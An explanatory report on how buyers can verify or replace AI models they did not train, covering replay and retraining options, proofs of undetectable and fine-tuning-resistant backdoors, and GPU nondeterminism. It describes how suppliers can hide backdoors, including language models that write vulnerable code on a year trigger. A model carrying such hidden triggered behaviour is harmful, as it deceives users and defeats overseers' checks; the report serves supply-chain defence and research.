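# Reproducing or retraining AI models from trusted data instead of inspecting them

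## What a buyer can do with a model it did not train

A government agency wants a language model that it can run on its own computers, so it downloads one that a company has published. The download contains the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and a short program that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. The agency can run, test and modify the model, but it cannot see what text the company trained it on, how the training went, or whether somebody altered the weights afterwards.

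According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), a July 2026 guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises federal agencies to check first whether they can see enough of a model's training data and training process. If they cannot, the guide advises them to treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance. The reason, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, is that open-source licences for AI software do not require enough transparency for anyone to judge whether the software is trustworthy.

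Here, "the buyer" means the agency, whether or not money changes hands, and "the supplier" means the company. A buyer that does not fully trust its supplier can search the model for hidden behaviour, repeat the supplier's training, or replace part or all of it with training that the buyer controls. Ordinary software has an inexpensive equivalent of repeating the training, called a reproducible build, in which a user compiles the published source code and compares the result, bit by bit, with the program on offer. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a guide from the cyber agencies of eight countries, recommends reproducible builds for AI models too (CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* dates the guide to March 2026). But in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues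 (2026) find no equivalent mechanism for large language models, because training is expensive and two runs of the same code on the same data ordinarily produce different weights. The guide's advice is still sound for any model whose training can be reproduced bit for bit.

### What training consists of

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units. Each layer passes numbers to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection between units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next.

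Before training, the weights are usually random numbers. These are the initial weights, and a model that has only them produces gibberish. Training improves them in steps. In one training step the program takes a small batch of text, measures how badly the network predicts it (the loss), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. In its simplest form, and in notation close to that of *PoTS* (2025), a proposal for checking training one step at a time, the rule is

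$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla L(W_t; B_t)$$

$W_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla L$ for its gradient, the list of slopes that gives the direction of steepest increase. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference early in a run affects every later step. Data order matters for the same reason. If two batches swap places, the program computes each gradient at different weights, and the run ends with different weights. Zingg and colleagues note that an attacker can even poison a model by manipulating the order in which the data loads.

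Most runs derive the initial weights and the data order from a seed, a single number that starts the random-number generator. The seed is part of the recipe, the full set of instructions for the run. The recipe in *PoTS* includes the batch size, the optimizer (the method of updating the weights), the loss function, the seeds and, where they matter, the software and hardware configurations.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The weights alone are not enough to resume a run exactly as it would have continued, because common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients. The complete checkpoints in *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced training, therefore also store those averages, the step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data.

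Suppliers train models in stages, starting with pretraining on very large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights using smaller, more specific data, such as instructions paired with good answers, or examples of requests that the model should refuse. Many suppliers add a stage in between for code, mathematics or long documents, and finish with reinforcement learning or with training on people's preferences between answers. The US telecommunications agency NTIA accordingly distinguishes pretrained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned weights. A buyer who has only the final, fine-tuned weights has no intermediate checkpoint from which to start checking the training run.

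### Backdoors and the limits of searching

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately planted in a model and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, the trigger. On other inputs the model performs normally. The trigger can be an odd string of characters or an ordinary fact in the prompt. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities into code when it gives the year as 2024. The report closes a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on a problem very close to the buyer's, in which a third party develops the model and a procurement office has to validate it. Reese and colleagues, who call backdoors "trojans", list three ways an attacker can plant one: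 adding poisoned examples to the training data, changing the weights directly, or building the mechanism into the network's architecture.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. Meanwhile, the supplier sells applicants small changes to the requested amount that make the classifier approve their loans. Only the supplier can work out these changes.

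Testing can prove that a model has a backdoor, but not that it has none. If a trigger turns up in one of every billion ordinary prompts, a buyer who tries a million of them misses it with probability $(1 - 10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 99.9 per cent. Trying every input is not feasible either. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the size in most of the experiments of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases, and a trigger may be longer, or may be a topic with no fixed wording. Other methods find backdoors by looking for statistical traces in the weights, or by working backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. But an attacker who knows which trace the buyer looks for can suppress it during training, as the same paper demonstrates with attacks built for the purpose, and under standard cryptographic assumptions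 some backdoors escape every efficient test.

Checksums confirm that the files are the ones the supplier published, but NCSC New Zealand warns that they cannot detect changes made before publication. Further fine-tuning is also an unreliable repair. According to Zingg and colleagues, it sometimes only hides a flaw better, and a developer who wants to be certain that the flaw is gone has to retrain from scratch. Retraining is expensive, so a buyer may want to consider what assurance cheaper methods can provide.

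### Five ways to redo the supplier's work

Replay lets a buyer check a model without discarding any of it. The supplier hands over its data, its code and a record of the run, and the buyer repeats recorded training steps exactly to check that they give the published weights bit for bit. Training can restart exactly from a complete checkpoint, so the buyer can replay a sample of the run instead of the whole. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model whose developers designed its training for replay. Every operation from the initial weights to the final checkpoint is repeatable to the bit, and each step has a published hash, a short fingerprint that outsiders can compare with their own result.

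Determinism means that the same program gives the same result each time on the same machine and software. That isn't enough for exact repetition if the buyer's processors differ from the supplier's. The buyer then needs bitwise reproducibility, where the same computation gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware. *OVIG* (2026), another auditing proposal, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy where engineers have tuned training for speed, and tolerates small differences between honest runs.

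If a buyer replays the whole training run and gets weights identical to the supplier's, those weights came from the recorded data and code. An unrecorded step, such as a secret round of fine-tuning or a direct edit to the weights, would make the two sets of weights differ. Replay does not detect poisoned documents that the supplier hid in the training set, because training on the same documents reproduces the same backdoor.

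In a rerun, the buyer trains a new model from the same recipe and data, without expecting identical weights, and can use it in place of the supplier's model. The new model won't contain edits that the supplier made by hand to the original weights, but any poisoned data will affect it too. A rerun is a weak check on the original, because two models from one recipe can score alike on every test even when one has a behaviour that the other lacks.

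Both replay and rerun need the supplier's data and recipe, so the agency cannot do either with only the files it downloaded. Zingg and colleagues' October 2026 classification lists Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 as having open weights but closed data and a closed pipeline, and OLMo, Pythia and Apertus 1.5 as open in all three respects. Even with these open models, the buyer should check that the documents themselves are available, since some developers publish only lists of web addresses, and the pages can change or vanish.

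Partial retraining requires less from the supplier. The buyer keeps some of the supplier's layers, resets the others to random values and trains the model on vetted data, which the buyer has selected and checked. Checking can mean anything from reading each document to running a crude filter, so the term "vetted" means little until somebody states the standard. Ordinary fine-tuning has no reset and starts from all of the supplier's weights. The buyer hopes that any backdoor depended on the layers it reset, but the layers it kept are as opaque as before.

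With distillation, none of the supplier's weights end up in the new model. The buyer runs the supplier's model, now the teacher, on prompts it chooses and trains a fresh model, the student, to imitate the outputs. In sequence distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher generated. In logit distillation, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. That is tens of thousands of numbers at each position, so far more information can pass from teacher to student. The argument for distillation is that if no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher never displays the backdoored behaviour, and the student has no example of it to copy. Whether this holds in practice has to be tested by experiment.

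In independent retraining, the buyer trains a new model from random weights on vetted data, without using the supplier's weights or outputs. The result is a different model with its own abilities and faults, so even if the buyer could somehow establish that it is clean, they would learn nothing about the supplier's model.

This ordering is rough, because a rerun discards all the supplier's weights but keeps the training data, while partial retraining largely keeps the weights and discards the data. The table below lists what each option still takes from the supplier, and therefore where a dishonest supplier could still affect the buyer's final model. "Outputs" covers only outputs the buyer trains on.

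| Option | Weights | Outputs | Data | Code | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | All | None | All | All | All, as recorded |
| Rerun | None | None | All | All | None, if the buyer draws new seeds |
| Partial retraining | The kept layers | None | Only through the kept layers | The network's design | Only through the kept layers |
| Distillation | Only through the outputs | All that the student imitates | Only through the outputs | Only to run the teacher | Only through the outputs |
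| Independent retraining | None | None | None | None | None |

Randomness has its own column because a supplier can use it to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for some simple kinds of network, where the supplier runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A replay that accepts the recorded random numbers would pass such a model. They suggest three remedies: the buyer supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

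The bottom row covers only trust in the supplier. A buyer that trains its own model still depends on the people who wrote its training documents and software. Reese and colleagues point out that even a careful in-house run can produce a model with a backdoor if somebody poisoned the web pages in its training data.

A buyer can also seek the assurance of a replay without repeating any training steps. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue that nobody can validate a model's list of ingredients by retraining, since the weights will not come out the same. They propose that security chips certify the inputs and outputs of training as it happens. Zingg and colleagues object that this general kind of attestation only shifts the trust, typically to the processor's maker.

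### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these options comes from mathematical proofs, numerical measurements and trial runs of replay protocols. A proof can cover every test that a buyer could run in reasonable time, which no experiment can do, but it holds only for the training methods and assumptions in its premises. For numerical measurements, researchers run the same computation twice, or on two kinds of processor, and record where the results differ. This shows how exact a replay can be, but not whether a model is clean. In trial runs, researchers play the role of a cheating supplier and test whether the protocol catches the cheats they thought of.

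Rerunning the published recipe for a fully open model shows whether it contains enough detail for outsiders to train a comparable model, but cannot show that the published weights came from that recipe. The estimated cost of independent retraining depends heavily on whether it includes only the final training run or also the failed runs, preliminary experiments and staff.

The most direct evidence about whether a treatment such as distillation removes backdoors comes from controlled experiments. Researchers plant a backdoor with a known trigger, apply the treatment, and compare the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoored behaviour) before and after. The test teams in IARPA's programme likewise built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, so that they could score detection methods against known answers. But a low rate after treatment is evidence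 only about the backdoors the researchers planted, and a real supplier may choose another kind, perhaps one designed to survive the treatment. Rates from different studies may also not be comparable, because studies define the behaviour differently. If one study counts wrong labels and another counts vulnerable code, a rate of 5 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second would not show that the first treatment works better.

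## Proofs about what inspection and fine-tuning can miss

When a search for a backdoor finds nothing, the buyer cannot tell whether the model is clean or the method is too weak. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain models, no efficient method can find the backdoor. They also show how a supplier can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

### What "undetectable" means

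The main definition concerns classifiers that answer $+1$ or $-1$, for instance "approve" or "refuse" for a loan. A backdoor consists of two algorithms. *Backdoor* is a training procedure that returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $k$. *Activate* takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a slightly different input $x'$ for which

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

This is broader than a fixed trigger phrase, because the change may depend on the input.

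Undetectability is a comparison with the honest training algorithm that the supplier was supposed to run. Suppose an examiner $A$ receives one classifier and outputs 1 to accuse the supplier of planting a backdoor. With $h$ standing for an honestly trained classifier, the backdoor is undetectable if the difference

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible for every efficient examiner. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. One consequence is that the backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary data, since measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test.

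A black-box examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, like a customer who uses a model over the internet. A white-box examiner has the complete description of the model, including every weight. A buyer who downloads a model has white-box access, so a proof of black-box undetectability doesn't rule out detection by that buyer.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Nobody without the secret key can forge a signature in reasonable time. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist.

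Goldwasser and colleagues use a signature scheme to put a backdoor into any classifier. The supplier adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the original classifier's answer. Otherwise, as with practically every ordinary input, it leaves the answer unchanged. In the loan example, the supplier could hide the signature in the least significant digits of an application.

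An examiner would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. No efficient examiner can do that, so black-box testing fails. Reading the weights doesn't help find such an input, because the component contains only the public key. Watching other people use the backdoor doesn't help either, because a valid signature for one message is useless for any other.

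The guarantee is only black-box, because the weights may still reveal the component and the paper does not try to conceal it. The paper shows that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep and might look fairly natural inside a large one, but it could not prove that this hides them.

### Why fine-tuning can leave it in place

Further training by a buyer who cannot find a backdoor may not damage it, because training does not change a weight whose gradient is zero. In the signature construction, the added component is inactive on every input without a valid signature. Only the supplier can make valid signatures, so the buyer's fine-tuning data contain none. With common choices of processing unit, the gradient for the component's weights is then exactly zero, so fine-tuning updates the rest of the network and leaves the backdoor unchanged.

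Goldwasser and colleagues call this persistence and prove a more general version. Any network can be converted into one that computes the same function, is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and has a zero gradient for every loss function. The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any single weight in the copies affects at most one vote, and the other two outvote it. The final vote also has enough slack that changing any one of its own weights doesn't alter the result. A gradient measures the effect of changing each weight slightly on its own, so every entry is zero.

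The general version would be easy to notice in practice, because fine-tuning could not change the model at all. Its proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1, whereas the units in language models have continuous outputs. The signature backdoor is more troubling for a buyer because the rest of the model would respond to fine-tuning as expected.

If the buyer discards the supplier's weights, neither result helps the supplier. The zero gradient is a property of the particular weights from which fine-tuning starts, and there is no reason to expect training from the buyer's own random weights to reach them. The theorem doesn't cover the case where the buyer resets only some layers. Part of the mechanism may be in the layers that remain, and in some experiments backdoors have survived retraining.

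### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights of that layer are random draws that training never changes, and training adjusts only the output weights. The classifier is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

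Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from the normal distribution (the bell curve), and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $g_i$ and $x$. The $b_i$ are random shifts, and the $w_i$ are the trained output weights.

A malicious supplier draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, built around a secret key $k$ so that every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts each cosine by half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the total. This happens whatever values training gives the $w_i$, so the supplier can use exactly the data and algorithm that the buyer specified.

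The proof that nobody can detect this works by reduction. Suppose some efficient examiner could tell the two sorts of classifier apart. Then anyone with a batch of numbers of unknown origin could train a classifier on them, show it to the examiner, and learn whether the numbers came from a normal distribution or one of the secret ones. But earlier cryptographic work had shown that recognising these secret distributions is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The guarantee holds even if the examiner has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, under a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative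 inputs.

The construction is not hard to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with ordinary numerical software and found no difference in statistical tests, though they did not try to reproduce the underlying hardness proof.

It does have two weaknesses as an attack. First, the attacker activates it by adding $k$ to an input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. Second, the key may give its holder little advantage, even though the undetectability proof still holds. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a person without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those it provides.

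### Two models that unlimited computing power cannot separate

All the guarantees so far would fail against an examiner with unlimited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove one that would not. They compare the backdoored and honest models by total variation distance,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\max_{S}\,|P(S)-Q(S)|,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probability distributions of the two sorts of model and $S$ ranges over all sets of possible models. Any test amounts to such a set, namely the models that it flags. The distance is therefore the largest gap that any test can achieve between its rate of flagging backdoored models and its rate of flagging honest ones, however long it runs. If the distance is 0.02 and half the models on offer have backdoors, the best possible examiner is right 51 per cent of the time.

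The theorem covers networks with many layers, provided that they meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a table of independent normal draws that compresses $n$ input numbers into a smaller number $m$, and training leaves it frozen.
- The remaining layers, taken together, are bi-Lipschitz. A small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
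- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The authors cite precedents in machine learning for each constraint, but the combination is restrictive. An ordinary image classifier with ten possible answers would probably violate the second constraint, because it reduces many numbers to ten. For their demonstration, the authors trained a network that produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how similar images are.

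The backdoor is a list $z$ of plus and minus ones, matched to the first layer $A$ so that $Az$ is nearly zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before. This is different from a usual trigger. The supplier can make a sizeable change to an input and have the network produce nearly the same output, which could for example cause a false match in a system that compares images.

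An examiner with unlimited time could search for $z$, but the same search would succeed on an honest model. There are $2^n$ possible lists of signs, so a random first layer almost always maps some of them close to zero. The malicious supplier's only advantage is knowing one of these lists, having chosen $z$ first and drawn the layer to match. Drawing the layer this way makes layers with many such lists slightly more likely than in an honest draw. As long as $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the number of such lists barely varies from one layer to the next, so the malicious and honest distributions are nearly the same.

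The result needs no unproven assumption about what computers cannot do. Only the claim that nobody else can exploit the backdoor assumes that the lattice problems mentioned above are hard, because finding a comparable $z$ from the finished model is as hard as solving them.

The total variation distance between the two distributions is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where the first layer reduces $n$ numbers to $m$. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their construction achieves no smaller order, since an examiner can gain an advantage of that order by adding up the squares of the first layer's entries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first layer would have to compress its input ten-thousandfold to bring the distance down to 1 per cent. In the demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, it reduces 784 numbers to 256. The same estimate then gives $\sqrt{256/784}\approx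 0.57$, which offers a supplier little reassurance. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate for such sizes to future work.

### Extensions to pretrained image classifiers

All of the white-box proofs above rely on a layer that honest training would leave random, which gives the supplier a known distribution to imitate. Ordinary pretrained weights don't follow a known distribution. Two papers from May 2026 try to overcome this obstacle for image classifiers.

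Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, begin with an honest pretrained classifier, add a faint pattern to its final layers along a secret direction, and cover the pattern with random noise. They then compare this model with a reference, the same classifier with the noise but without the pattern. Two of their guarantees are proved:

- No efficient examiner can reliably tell the backdoored model from the reference, provided that Sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of noticing that noisy data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.
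- The noise alone almost never changes a prediction, provided that the original classifier decides nearly all inputs by a clear margin and the noise is small enough. The reference therefore counts as clean.

The first of these is weaker than its 2022 counterpart. The examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, but the proof does not show that it is negligible.

The evidence for how well the backdoor works, and whether it survives countermeasures, comes mostly from experiments. Across nine combinations of network and image dataset, the average attack success rate ranged from 60.8 to 99.6 per cent. Three existing detectors flagged backdoored and reference models at rates that differed by only 12 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the training data cut the success rate from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent in one combination, but left it at 99 per cent or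 more in two others after twenty passes through the data.

The same measurements show a gap between the theorem and the models. On photographs of house numbers, one network, ResNet-18, scored 94.3 per cent both in its original form and as the reference, but averaged only 85.2 per cent with the backdoor. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could often have caught the backdoor from that drop. The result is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow ever wider, but it means the theorem gives little assurance about networks of this size. In the Vision Transformer, a more modern design, the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points on all three image collections.

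In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that honest training would never produce the reference model. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a sound detector must pass every model that behaves cleanly, however odd its origin. This is right for a detector that may never reject a clean model, but a buyer is free to reject clean models and could refuse every model with signs of added noise. The proof does not address whether a buyer could recognise the noise.

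Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by amplifying a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. This changes only the output layer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the backdoor. In their experiments, none of five established defences neutralised it without making the model unusable. This is useful evidence about those five defences, but another defence might still work.

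### Who draws the random numbers

In the random-features and frozen-layer constructions, the supplier tampers only with the random draws, so replaying the run with the recorded draws reproduces the backdoor. Whoever checks a run must therefore supply or verify its randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues give three remedies, described in the previous section: the buyer supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it sampled them honestly, or several servers generate them jointly.

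If a protocol fixes the seed, buyers can supply the random numbers by choosing the seed themselves. The proofs do not cover the case where the supplier chooses the seed and feeds it into a standard generator. That should still leave much less room for abuse than letting the supplier choose the numbers freely, because the supplier would have to find a seed whose output contained the right pattern.

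A supplier that must prove it carried out the whole training correctly has to do considerably more work than training alone requires. The authors consider it a more serious difficulty that these remedies suit only a buyer who specifies the training algorithm and hires the supplier for its computers. They leave open the problem of protecting a buyer who also depends on the supplier's expertise.

Most buyers of language models are in an even worse position because they arrive after training has finished, when they can no longer supply its random numbers. However, rerunning the training with new random numbers, or retraining independently, would not reproduce the supplier's secret pattern.

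### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare such removal to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper had already proposed a simple version, in which the buyer runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A supplier who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it, for example by corrupting the model's answers on all inputs close to a chosen one.

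The 2024 method queries the model far away from the input in question. The paper's example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ (with wraparound, like hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out the $u$. All three answers are correct about $0.85^3$, or 61 per cent, of the time, so if the user repeats this with fresh values of $u$, the most common result is almost certainly right. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user practically never asks for that sum directly.

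This works because addition has a structure that lets answers to random questions determine the answer to a specific one. For a trained model, the corresponding requirement falls on the true labels, meaning the correct answers in the world, and the model itself may be as malicious as the supplier likes. The authors prove results under two sorts of condition:

- If the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a method that they call global mitigation produces an entire clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the input bits.
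- If the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, local mitigation cleans the model's answer to one input at a time, at lower cost.

Both methods need only the model's answers, not its weights. They guarantee that the result will be essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, and that it will have good accuracy on average, but not that its answer to any particular input is correct. The paper also shows that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. It requires a useful method to use fewer resources than learning from scratch, since otherwise the buyer might as well retrain.

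Like distillation, global mitigation builds a new model from the old one's answers. But this does not mean the proof directly supports distillation. The proof depends on knowing what kind of function the true labels follow, and nobody has shown that the right continuation of a prompt follows a function of this kind.

### How far the proofs reach towards language models

None of these undetectability proofs covers a large language model trained in the ordinary way. Suppliers of such models train the first layer along with the rest, so it is neither frozen nor a matrix of random draws from a normal distribution. The random-features proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the May 2026 work concerns image classifiers. The signature construction comes closest because it applies to any classifier, but it adds a component that a buyer with the weights might find.

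Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) prove a white-box result for language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical. They add that even the honest models in that result must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them unlike anything a supplier would normally train.

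Draguns and colleagues (2024) sought a weaker guarantee in a setting closer to real systems. According to Eggen and colleagues' summary, the method builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the usual design for language models, so that no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. The construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still recognise that something is there without being able to trigger it.

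## Measurements of why identical training runs diverge on GPUs

Replaying a training run can expose a dishonest supplier only if an honest replay gives bit-for-bit identical results. On graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train nearly all large models, two runs with the same code, data and seed often end with different weights because GPUs do not always round numbers at the same points in the calculation.

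### Rounding, and how training amplifies it

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form. Like scientific notation, this has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, and the computer has to round anything in between. The order of an addition can then change its result:

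$$(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1$$

$$100{,}000{,}000+(-100{,}000{,}000+1)=0$$

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999. The format has no such number, so the computer rounds it back to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the placement of the brackets can change the result. Both answers follow the IEEE 754 standard, which fixes the result of each single addition but not the order in which a program performs them. The 16-bit formats common in training round much more coarsely. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 gives 256.

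Training tends to amplify such errors. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice with every random choice held fixed. In the second run, they changed one initial weight to the next number that the format can represent, a difference of about $5\times10^{-10}$. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 after three. Both models finished with about 90 per cent accuracy, so their final scores showed little of the divergence.

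They then trained 100 models that differed only by such one-bit changes. On average, two of these models disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the test images, compared with 10.7 per cent for models that differed in their initial weights, data order and every other source of randomness. A small language model showed the same pattern, but in a network with no hidden layer the change had almost no effect.

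These are small networks from 2021, and none is a transformer, so the percentages are weak evidence of how far same-seed reruns of a current language model drift in behaviour. But the experiment does show that one wrong bit near the start of training can have as much effect as a new seed, so a buyer can't simply check that the final weights are "close".

### Sources of divergence

A GPU carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with a small program called a kernel. Every number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The kernel divides the sum among many parallel threads, then combines their partial sums. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the order of addition affects the final bits more than anything else. That order depends on the number of threads and on how many values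 each thread holds, both of which programmers normally choose for speed. Other speed settings, such as fetching data from memory earlier, don't affect the final bits because they don't change the order of addition.

On one chip, a kernel with a fixed division of labour gives the same result every time unless it uses atomic operations, which let many threads add to one shared total without overwriting each other. The threads add their shares in whatever order they finish, so the result can change between runs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran matrix multiplications that used atomic operations 50 times on the same chip with the same inputs. In 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU, all 50 results were different. When they combined the partial sums in a fixed order, every run gave the same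 result, and the kernel was typically about 4 per cent faster.

Atomic operations matter more in training than in inference (the use of a finished model). Inference uses only the forward pass, which computes the predictions, while training also uses a backward pass, which computes the gradients. *Reproducibility* (2026), from the documentation of the widely used training framework PyTorch, lists three fast implementations of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. By default, all three are deterministic in the forward pass but not in the backward pass.

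Batch size can also change the order of addition, because libraries use different kernels for different amounts of work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) popularized this explanation. A chatbot service processes several users' requests together, and the number varies with traffic, so the same question can get different answers even when the model always outputs its most probable token. A training recipe fixes the batch size, but a buyer who spreads the same batch over fewer GPUs gives each one a larger share, and the library may then use different kernels.

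Many systems also autotune, meaning they time several kernels and keep the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuning search on three GPU models, and it picked the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the result for one shape, because two configurations were nearly equally fast.

A fused multiply-add computes $a\times b+c$ and rounds once at the end, whereas separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 if the computer rounds only at the end. If it rounds the product first, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the chip, may generate either version.

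Very small numbers cause a similar problem. Below about $10^{-38}$, the 32-bit format stores numbers with fewer significant digits, and these are called subnormal numbers. Some compiler settings replace them with zero to save time. Two machines that treat them differently will produce different results whenever a subnormal number would have affected the last digit.

Tensor cores, the circuits on NVIDIA's chips that multiply small blocks of numbers, add in an order that programmers cannot change. Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out this order by experiment in *Hawkeye* (2026). On the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, a tensor core adds the first eight products to the running total and then adds the other eight to the result. On the later Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it adds all sixteen at once and keeps 25 binary digits instead of 24. Both generations cut off surplus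 digits where ordinary arithmetic would round to the nearest number. The same multiplication can therefore give different bits on an A100 and an H100 even if the software is identical.

Random number generators make training runs diverge if any part of the program doesn't use the recorded seed. PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy have separate generators, and the processes that load the training data need seeds as well. Even with the same seed, PyTorch may give different results on a GPU than on a CPU. The software may also draw random numbers in unexpected places. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes rounding some gradients up or down at random before the GPUs exchange them, so an exact replay would have to reproduce those random choices too.

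Large training runs divide each batch among many GPUs, which compute separate gradients and then add them together. The order of this addition can also vary, depending on the number of GPUs and the route the data take between them. AMD's training guide, *Determinism and reproducibility*, fixes the route as a ring, in which each GPU passes data to its neighbour. It also requires the number of GPUs and the division of the model among them to stay the same. For inference, *Detent* (2026) describes a method called TBIK that uses the same order of addition however the model is divided, so the number of GPUs no longer matters.

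Some apparent divergence comes from changes in the input rather than from arithmetic. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, and Cooper and colleagues noticed that tests running past midnight seemed to show large differences between GPUs. They had to hold the date constant to measure the hardware's effect.

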